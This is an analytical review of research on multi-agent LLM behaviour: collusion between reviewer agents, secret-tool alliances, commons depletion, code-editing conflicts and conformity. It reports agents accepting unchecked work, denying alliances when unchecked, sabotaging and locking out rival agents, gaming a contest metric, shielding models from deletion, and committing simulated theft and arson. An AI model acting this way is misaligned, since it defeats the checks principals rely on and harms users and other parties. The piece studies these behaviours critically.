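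The agents might have been repeating themselves. To test this, Cahyono took histories from before the first joint acceptance, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow summaries. Of the first 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances. But explicit permission is a much stronger cue than an end to payments, so this test rules out only the crudest kind of repetition.

Collusion relied on memory in all three models, though on different parts of it. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost its past messages, while DeepSeek continued after losing any one part of its memory. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let the agents remember only their last five episodes. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, whereas pairs with full memories still colluded in 72 per cent of episodes. Deleting only the agents' private notes may therefore not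 stop the collusion.

### Replacing a partner

Wiping one agent's memory is like replacing it with a newcomer. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so joint acceptance ended. But the remaining agent still accepted such work in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

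Cahyono describes this collusion as a convention, but people follow a convention because others do, and these agents continued after their partners had stopped. The newcomers had some influence, since the remaining GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often than they had with their old partners. Still, each agent seems mainly to have learned for itself that a summary was good enough, and GPT-6-Luna pairs never made an explicit agreement. "Collusion" is a loose word for two agents separately learning the same bad habit, although their principal loses the checking either way.

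If the reward continued, the newcomer could learn the habit too. Cahyono counted how often a pair accepted each other's work in two episodes within five episodes of the change.

| Model | One colluder kept | Both agents new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion can return faster when one colluder remains, because only the newcomer has to start accepting. It still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from another model family. Replacing one offender is therefore a weak remedy while the reward favours accepting.

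### Repairing the channel

Collusion ended at once when Cahyono removed the character limit. To check that the agents were reading the logs, Cahyono planted faults in one agent's work. The former colluders accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces and agents with wiped memories accepted none, so the agents could apparently check work properly once they had the evidence.

They may not have had to choose to send that evidence, though, because Cahyono's settings list its delivery as scripted. Agents left to themselves don't always send a log that would fit. When Luo and colleagues gave untrained Qwen agents a channel large enough for the logs, 35 per cent of verdicts were acceptances without the complete log, even when the researchers ignored differences in punctuation and formatting. Someone therefore has to make sure that the log arrives, even if the channel can carry it.

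The habit also seems to have been narrow. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, colluding agents accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work, and an auditor then asked them whether they had received their partner's full log. An honest no would lose the partner 10 points, but none of the 60 replies was a lie. The agents also accepted only 2 of 27 wrong answers when the partner admitted having doubts about them.

In another experiment, reported in April 2026 by researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, models acted to save other models from deletion without being told to, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*. Critics replied that the set-up may have prompted this behaviour, partly because the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. One of the researchers said that the team was describing an outcome and not claiming a motive.

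### Common sense or wrongdoing

Agents that accept a good summary can reasonably be defended, because the rule is impossible to satisfy and rejecting everything would block a great deal of correct work. Many employees would also move on after reading a summary that looked fine. Cahyono calls this a reasonable adaptation at first, but finds it harder to justify once the reward has stopped or the partner has changed.

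The agents could have obeyed, however, by rejecting, since their instructions told them to maximise reward while complying with the rule. Anyone who relied on an acceptance would also assume that the reviewer had read the log. A conscientious employee would probably tell a manager that the rule was unworkable, but the joint-task game has no manager to tell. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments in which coding agents could report a defective test instead of cheating on it. The joint-task game lacks such an option, so it cannot show which agents would have spoken up.

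The defence also assumes that the summaries helped agents tell good work from bad. Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that they didn't. The untrained Qwen agents gave 200 verdicts in the game with the small channel. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| Work under review | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 124 | 50 | 71% |
| Wrong | 21 | 5 | 81% |

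With only 26 wrong pieces, the difference between 71 and 81 per cent means little, but there is no sign that the agents were catching mistakes. This is unsurprising, since an agent that has made an honest mistake will probably write a confident summary of its work. Accepting work was a sensible way to earn points, but it made the agents' verdicts a poor check on quality. Much of the blame belongs to whoever set a reward that conflicted with the rule, but an operator who trusted those verdicts would still have used faulty work.

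Agents can learn to resist the reward. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen on the same game with a different scoring system, which gave 1 point for a correct verdict based on the full log, took away 1 point for accepting without it and gave nothing for rejecting without it. They then tested the model under the original rewards and feedback. Both agents accepted without the full log in 1 per cent of episodes, down from 65 per cent, and they solved about as many tasks as before. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts. When the full log arrived, trained agents accepted 92 per cent of the time, so they hadn't simply learned to reject. Luo and colleagues tested only this one game and don't know how well the training would carry over to other rules.

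### Accepting a secret advantage

The agents in the joint-task game gradually learned to break a rule, while *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested a more deliberate choice. Zeng and Rudzicz offered a player in a four-player game either a private channel to one other player or secret hints for the two of them. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and the player was free to refuse. A player who accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

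Ten of the twelve models tested accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that the tool was unfair but accepted it because it would help to win. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time but still always accepted the channel.

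Refusing an alliance can protect the other players because it takes two willing members to form one. In the group of four models shown in the table, only Claude refused.

| Model receiving the offer | Accepts channel | Channel alliance forms | Accepts hints | Hint alliance forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
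| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude as their partner for the hints 97 and 95 per cent of the time, respectively, and Claude always refused. Gemini usually chose GPT-4.1, which agreed, so Claude's refusal did not stop that alliance. If players chose partners at random, one refuser among the three candidates would block only a third of alliances. Claude blocked so many because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose it so often, and a model that learned to ask another player could avoid its refusal.

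The refusals also depended on wording. When the tool was described as private but not as unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent. When the offer included ethical concerns instead, every larger model accepted at most 16 per cent of the time. Someone recruiting an agent into a cartel would have no reason to mention such concerns.

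Newer models showed the same weakness.

| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer because the other players keep to the announced rules and can't detect the alliance. But one of the games, Liar's Bar, involves bluffing about cards, and the standard offer appeared to come from the game's designer, so a player might reasonably think the tool was part of the game. Most models still accepted when the offer didn't mention the designer, which weakens this excuse. The excuse remains plausible for the neutral offers, so accepting one of those is weaker evidence that a model would knowingly wrong anyone.

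The researchers also let four small open models play with the tools, repeating each condition three times. In Liar's Bar, a player can challenge the previous player's claim about the cards. Allies with a private channel cut their challenge rate from 98 to 31 per cent, largely because they had promised not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game, while the other players' scores stayed at about 3.

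In Cleanup, players gather apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean, and they can freeze a neighbour for five steps. With the private channel, the outsiders' average score fell from 5.5 apples a game to 0.3, but the allies' average also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. The allies froze other players no more often than before. They may have chosen their targets better, though the experiment doesn't establish this. An investigator who looked only for unusual profits would have missed the alliance, because nearly all the evidence was in the victims' losses.

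Asking the agents may not reveal an alliance either. Zeng and Rudzicz asked newer models that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so. The models almost always told the truth when the questioner could check the record. When the questioner couldn't, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials don't show that it regarded the secret tools as wrong.

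## Experiments with shared resources and conflicting tasks

Players who accept a secret tool know that it gives them an advantage over someone else. Agents that share a lake, a battery or a piece of software can do just as much damage without being offered such a tool, but it is harder to tell whether they didn't care about the others or didn't know what their actions would lead to. A designer needs to know which, because better information won't help agents that wouldn't act on it.

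### The fishing lake

Piatti and colleagues built the shared lake as part of GovSim, the first simulation of shared resources for language-model agents. Five copies of one model fish for up to twelve months. Each month they choose their catches privately, then the simulation publishes what everyone took and the agents talk freely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake is dead and the run ends. The main measure is the *survival rate*, the share of runs that last all twelve months. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging restraint or greed.

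In 2024 the researchers tested fifteen models on the lake and on two versions with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3 per cent, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 and GPT-4 Turbo at 40. Most of the others never survived a full year, and some of the small ones never got past the first month. When the researchers stopped the better models from talking, overuse rose by about 22 per cent. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent, although in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

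Much of this failure seems to come from not knowing how much is safe to take. When the researchers asked models individually how much to take, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at choosing sustainable amounts kept their resources alive longer. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The warning applies *universalisation*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Groups given the warning survived four months longer on average.

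But the sentence also gave the sustainable limit, which the agents otherwise had to work out themselves, so the gain may have come as much from knowing the limit as from ethical reasoning. Testing a sentence that gave the limit without mentioning everyone else would have separated the two effects. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing test with three runs per model. Large models could sustain the lake with or without the sentence, while small ones failed without it, as one would expect if the small models mainly needed to be told the limit.

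### When there is barely enough

Newer models have more trouble when the resource is scarce. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, each of five fishers needs 7 units a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. A full lake yields 50 units a round, and the group needs 35. With eight recent models, 52.5 per cent of groups got through twelve rounds without anyone starving. That fell to 5 per cent when the lake gradually shrank, so that total supply only just matched what the fishers needed.

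Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a similar threshold with electricity. Four copies of a model each ran a household that produced surplus power by day and needed power at night. They shared a reserve that refilled fastest when it was partly full. The researchers told each copy to keep its own supply running, and the copies couldn't talk to each other or see what the others took. The researchers tested recent GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and all three preserved the reserve as long as demand didn't exceed its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, all three drained the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and then suffered more shortages themselves.

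The agents could have avoided this by using less power early on. The researchers calculated that four entirely selfish users would have sustained the reserve if they valued the next round's service at 95 per cent of the current round's, so selfishness doesn't explain the collapse. The agents behaved more like selfish users who cared much less about the future, which is why Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe them as impatient. Ignorance could also explain the collapse. The calculation assumes that users know how the reserve works, but nobody showed the agents how total demand compared with the refill rate, and they couldn't see each other's withdrawals.

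### Reasoning and free-riding

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that better reasoning made agents cooperate less, although it should help if agents overfish because they can't foresee the consequences. They used a *public goods game*, where players pay into a common fund instead of drawing from one. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among the members of a group. If all seven contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. But an agent gets back only about 0.23 (1.6/7) of each token it contributes, so each does better by letting the others pay.

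Each round, agents could also choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. The researchers compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted an agent as a free-rider if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
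| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The free-riders understood the rules. An o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. But the researchers had deliberately given the agents no goal, so each agent had to guess whether to play for itself or for the group. The reasoning models may have recognised the game from textbooks and given the standard answer.

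The evidence that reasoning itself causes free-riding is also weaker than the title suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the others in much more than reasoning. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini, its average contribution went up. The high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* provides a cleaner comparison because it tests the same models with and without extended reasoning. In its harshest setting, the lake could no longer feed all five fishers, but they could pass binding laws, including laws that expelled a member. Extended reasoning raised the number of groups that reached the end with nobody starving from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40. All 11 succeeded by expelling members, so reasoning helped these groups survive by making them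 readier to sacrifice someone. Researchers who measured only survival would mistake this for better cooperation.

### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the incentive to withhold information. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could send a piece without penalty and keep a copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole group. The best policy was to ask for missing pieces, send whatever anyone asked for and submit finished tasks. A program that did this completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

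The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. Software either sent all the requests, so that an agent's main remaining job was to answer them, or answered every request, so that the agent only had to ask and submit. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of what perfect play achieves.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
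|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking and submitting. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly once it no longer needed replies from other copies of itself. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and similar models withhold information even though they gain nothing by it. The agents' private notes often described withholding information as a deliberate strategy.

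That conclusion fits o3-mini less well. It answered 95 per cent of requests when nothing was automated, but its output fell by two thirds when software sent the requests for it. An agent that was unwilling to help would have refused people from the start. It may have failed to keep up with the automatic requests, or it may have given lower priority to requests that no agent had written. In either case, the low score in the middle column doesn't prove a bad motive.

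The distinction matters in practice because different remedies worked for different models. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence. Models that withheld information improved when the researchers paid a small bonus for sharing it.

Across the eight models Yadav and colleagues tested, general capability had almost no correlation with output. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a similar result from 25 models and 38 games. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play once. The company that trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning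 ability. Between generations, cooperation fell from 50 to 6 per cent in OpenAI's Mini models and rose from 8 to 57 per cent in Google's Flash models. A business that upgrades its agent may therefore find that the new model cooperates much more or much less than the old one, even if it is better at everything the business tested.

Models that cooperate equally often can also have different motives. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half its games through the ninth of ten rounds, but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not have applied the reasoning that favours betrayal in the last round.

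### Leaders and kings

Groups of people often appoint someone to look after a shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim. In each of six cycles, four candidates each proposed a fishing policy and the other agents voted. The candidates had assigned characters, ranging from altruistic to competitive. The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still chose its own catch. Averaged over three models, groups with elections caught 55.4 per cent more in total than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6 per cent longer.

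The results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful show where this gain came from. The equality score is 1 when all the agents catch the same amount.

| Leadership | Runs that lasted | Total catch | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 118 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 63% | 179 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, cares about the group | 90% | 221 | 0.97 |
| Fixed, competitive | 0% | 101 | 0.78 |

A well-chosen permanent leader did better than elections on every measure. Elections beat fixed leaders only on average, because the fixed leaders' average includes competitive leaders, who emptied the lake almost at once. Voters rarely chose competitive candidates, so elections mainly protected the group against a bad leader. Elections protected the group less well when the prompts allowed agents to mislead each other. In those conditions, with mostly self-interested candidates, the share of runs that lasted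 fell from 50 to 10 per cent.

These leaders could only persuade, but Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent real power over a shared pool of 120 dollars. Four copies of a model played for twelve rounds, and each could take up to 30 dollars a round. The pool doubled each round but could not exceed 120 dollars. In one version, a boss moved last, after seeing what the others took. In another, a king moved last and could take everything left. The final version also let the king lie about the size of the pool. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

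| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The kings' greed also lowered their own scores. An agent earns a point for every 3 dollars it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. If all four agents take 15 dollars, the pool recovers fully and each earns 5 + 15 = 20 points a round, or 240 over the game. If the other three take 15 dollars each in the first round and the king takes the remaining 75, the king earns 25 points and the game ends. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96 per cent of what was left, and their groups collapsed in the first round.

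The models had the relevant knowledge. In a separate quiz, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount every time, and all six models in the table scored at least 92 per cent when asked to choose between grabbing everything now and a restrained strategy that paid more over several rounds. Choosing between two stated options is easier than noticing the choice while playing. Even so, the gap between quiz and play suggests that giving an agent the facts won't be enough if it has the power to take everything. The peasants were also helpless, since they could neither talk to the king nor punish him. Detecting his lies didn't help them either. In the quiz, o4-mini spotted every false announcement, yet its groups collapsed in every run with a lying king.

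### Three agents and one program

Agents can also come into conflict at work, where there may be no sustainable share for each to take. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 after noticing similar behaviour in real use. It let three copies of the same Claude model edit one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The three tasks were incompatible because only one version could run. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

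With every model, the agents saw their work disappear and quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to disable each other's work and protect their own, often while hiding what they were doing. None of the agents was malicious or had been told to harm anyone; they had only been given different instructions.

Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four outcomes: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three accepted a truce, or the conflict was still going when time ran out. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

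The agents fought because they lacked information, and they often stopped once they had it. In many of the successful episodes, they explained their instructions to each other, apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide. But their ignorance doesn't fully excuse what they did before that, because an agent whose work keeps vanishing can stop and ask its principal what is going on. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out while noting that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", so it had at least considered that the interference might be innocent.

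Anthropic doesn't conclude from the truces that more capable models get along better. Its Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and their greater skill let them use force sooner. An ending recorded as a truce can therefore follow a good deal of damage. Success in simple games didn't predict good behaviour here. Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, was among the worst in these experiments, perhaps because players in the prisoner's dilemma are told that they have a partner and what that partner can gain.

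A truce can also fail the people the agents work for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gracefully gave up their assignments. Two of the three users would therefore not get what they had asked for, because of a contest that none of the users had approved.

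## Experiments on how agents change in each other's company

When researchers keep an agent's model the same but change its neighbours, its place in a team or its rewards, its conduct usually changes. A test in one setting may therefore not hold in another. The reason for the change is often simpler than bad influence. The agent may be reacting to an attack, or may never have been given a crucial fact.

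### Five towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town that runs continuously and put ten agents in it for 15 days. They set up five versions. Four used a different model each for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

Each agent has a job, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for moving about, talking, writing and voting. Its energy runs down constantly, and it dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by persuading the others that their work deserves a grant. The software also lets them steal credits, punch a neighbour or set fire to a building, although the instructions describe all of these as crimes.

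| Town | Alive at the end | Violations per 100 actions | Verified lies | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4 | 12 | 15 |

The table shows that the Gemini agents broke the rules most often and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents rarely broke them and all died. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) therefore oversimplifies when it says that some models created stable homes while others burned everything down. Desperation, as suggested by the title of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, might explain stealing credits, but punching and arson don't restore any energy. The Claude agents committed no crimes but told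 the most lies that the researchers could verify. Typically, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the records showed that it had some.

The mixed town is the real test of company. The table counts threats as violence.

| Model | Agent | All violations | Arsons | Thefts | Violence | Violations per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Flora | 114 | 28 | 9 | 77 | 7.8 |
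| Gemini | Mira | 102 | 25 | 11 | 66 | 3.1 |
| Gemini | Anchor | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Grok | Blackbox | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Grok | Anvil | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Grok | Genome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Spark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Claude | Kade | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Claude | Lovely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations. The two Claude agents committed 3 in 8,168 actions, whereas ten Claude agents had earlier committed none when living only with each other. Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift* and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of those around it.

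Kade, a Claude agent, threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, all on day 10. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived in the same town and did nothing similar. Kade's three acts therefore don't support the claim that Claude became unsafe around badly behaved agents.

Nobody burned down a home in the all-Claude town, so we can't tell from that town how a Claude agent would respond. Kade may have had the same disposition in both places and been provoked in only one. Its conduct still changed, which is a form of drift and matters to anyone who has to live alongside such an agent. But nothing suggests that Kade picked up its neighbours' habits, since it never attacked anyone else.

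The numbers are also very small, since Kade's three acts amount to a single episode. In the all-Claude town, the agent in Kade's role took 1,826 actions, so ten agents like it would take about 18,000. If Claude agents had one such episode per 8,168 actions everywhere, the all-Claude town would be expected to have about two, with about a one-in-nine chance of having none. The comparison is reversed for lying, because none of the confirmed lies in the mixed town came from a Claude agent.

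Grok changed more. Its agents committed 4.6 violations per 100 actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4 in the mixed town, a drop Akkil and colleagues attribute to restraint by calmer neighbours. They may be right, but Grok's agents held ten jobs in the all-Grok town and only three in the mixed one, and the instructions for some jobs make violations more likely. Those for Anchor, the conflict mediator, recommend physical confrontation. Anchor and Flora took part in the fighting on the first day in the all-Grok town, and both of those jobs went to Gemini in the mixed town. Grok's violation rate may therefore have fallen partly because of the jobs its agents no longer held.

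The model matters a great deal even when the job is the same. In Kade's job, risk researcher, a Grok agent among other Grok agents committed 3.6 violations per 100 actions, compared with 0.07 for Claude in the mixed town. But Anchor, which ran on the same model as Flora, committed only 3 violations in the whole run, so the model doesn't fully explain an agent's behaviour either.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they published figures for only one representative run of each. Readers therefore can't tell how much the totals vary between runs. The paper also reports 28 arsons for Flora in one place and 56 in another. I trust the large differences between models more than the small changes between towns.

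### How a group chooses a name

Groups of agents can develop preferences that none of their members began with. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with a *naming game*. Two agents, drawn at random from a group of 24, each pick a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. The agents remember their last five meetings, and their instructions don't mention a wider group.

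With ten letters available, groups of agents on all four models tested ended up using a single letter. Any letter would have worked equally well, but groups settled on some much more often than others. Some models favoured certain letters from the start, which explains only part of this pattern. When the choice was between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, yet groups of these agents still tended to settle on M.

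The bias appeared at the third meeting. Agents that had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, played M next 85 per cent of the time. Agents with the same history but with M and Q swapped might have been expected to play Q just as often, but they did so only 45 per cent of the time. Across all the likely histories, M now made up 56 per cent of the choices.

The lead then grows. If 56 per cent of agents play M, two agents drawn at random will match on M about 32 per cent of the time and on Q about 19 per cent. An agent that has just matched almost always repeats its letter, so more agents keep playing M than Q.

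An inspector who tested a single agent before it had interacted with others would find no preference. That hardly matters when the preference is between letters of the alphabet, but a group could in principle come to prefer some kinds of customer over others in the same way. Ashery and colleagues haven't tested this, but they list conventions about gender and race as a next step.

They did test how easily a few agents can overturn a convention. They started with a group whose members remembered nothing but the established letter, then added agents that always played the other one. The size of minority needed to convert everyone varied enormously:

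- With Llama 3, 2 per cent was enough to overturn the weaker letter, which is one agent in a group of 48.
- With Llama 2, overturning a convention could take 67 per cent, which is no longer a minority.
- With Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent. For language models, the threshold depends on the model and on which convention is being challenged, so there is evidently no single figure that a platform operator could use as a safety margin.

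Critics objected that the models might be repeating what they had read about such games, and that it is trivial for an agent to stick with a winning word. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. I find the reply mostly convincing. A model that had read about the naming game might well know that groups converge, but that wouldn't explain why it favours M after one sequence of failures and not after its mirror image. The bigger limitation is that the agents had no reason to care which letter won. An agent trained to consider an act wrong would have a reason to resist a committed minority, and this experiment can't measure how strongly it would resist.

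### A thousand agents

In the naming game, agents earned points for agreeing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave no points in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent began with one of two meaningless labels, such as k or z. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's labels and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

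For nearly all of the ten models, one formula described the choices. Let *m* be the share of agents holding k minus the share holding z. The next agent picks k with probability

*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. If 60 agents in 100 hold k, then *m* is 0.2, and the formula gives these probabilities.

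| Majority force β | Chance that the next agent picks k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3.75 | 82% |

When β is below 1, agents pick k less often than its current share, so the majority shrinks towards an even split. When β is above 1, the majority grows, though a few dissenters may remain. Complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

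For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a group size above which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest group they tried. These models are now old, but the more capable ones generally followed the majority more strongly, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models are more independent.

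Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports De Marzo's warning that conformity alone can lead a population of aligned agents into a stable, misaligned state. This experiment doesn't establish that, because neither label was better. Öz notes that it did not cover agents' ability to resist a majority that is wrong.

In one check, the researchers named the options "yes" and "no", and the models preferred "yes" so strongly that they no longer reliably followed even a unanimous group. This gives some reason for hope, because it shows that a preference that comes from training can outweigh a group's influence. It remains unclear whether an ethical preference would do the same, since a preference for the word "yes" is a poor model for one.

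Agents can also make the same choices without influencing each other. When Anthropic started 30 agents building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Copies of a model produce much the same ideas, so an operator who sees twenty agents make the same mistake shouldn't assume that one of them started it. If none did, removing one agent wouldn't help, but using different models might.

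### Facts that only one agent knows

Following the group is harmful when the group is wrong and one of its members could correct it. Anthropic tested this with a *hidden profile*, a task that psychologists use to study committees. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the worse option, and the facts that would reverse the decision are divided among them.

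Suppose four agents all know the same two good things about Ann, and each also knows one good thing about Bea that the others don't. Alone, each agent counts two points for Ann and one for Bea. If they pool what they know, the count is two for Ann and four for Bea. Getting this right doesn't take cleverness, but each agent must mention its own fact and take the others' facts seriously.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. In each one, a group of agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups went wrong in pooling the evidence rather than in weighing it.

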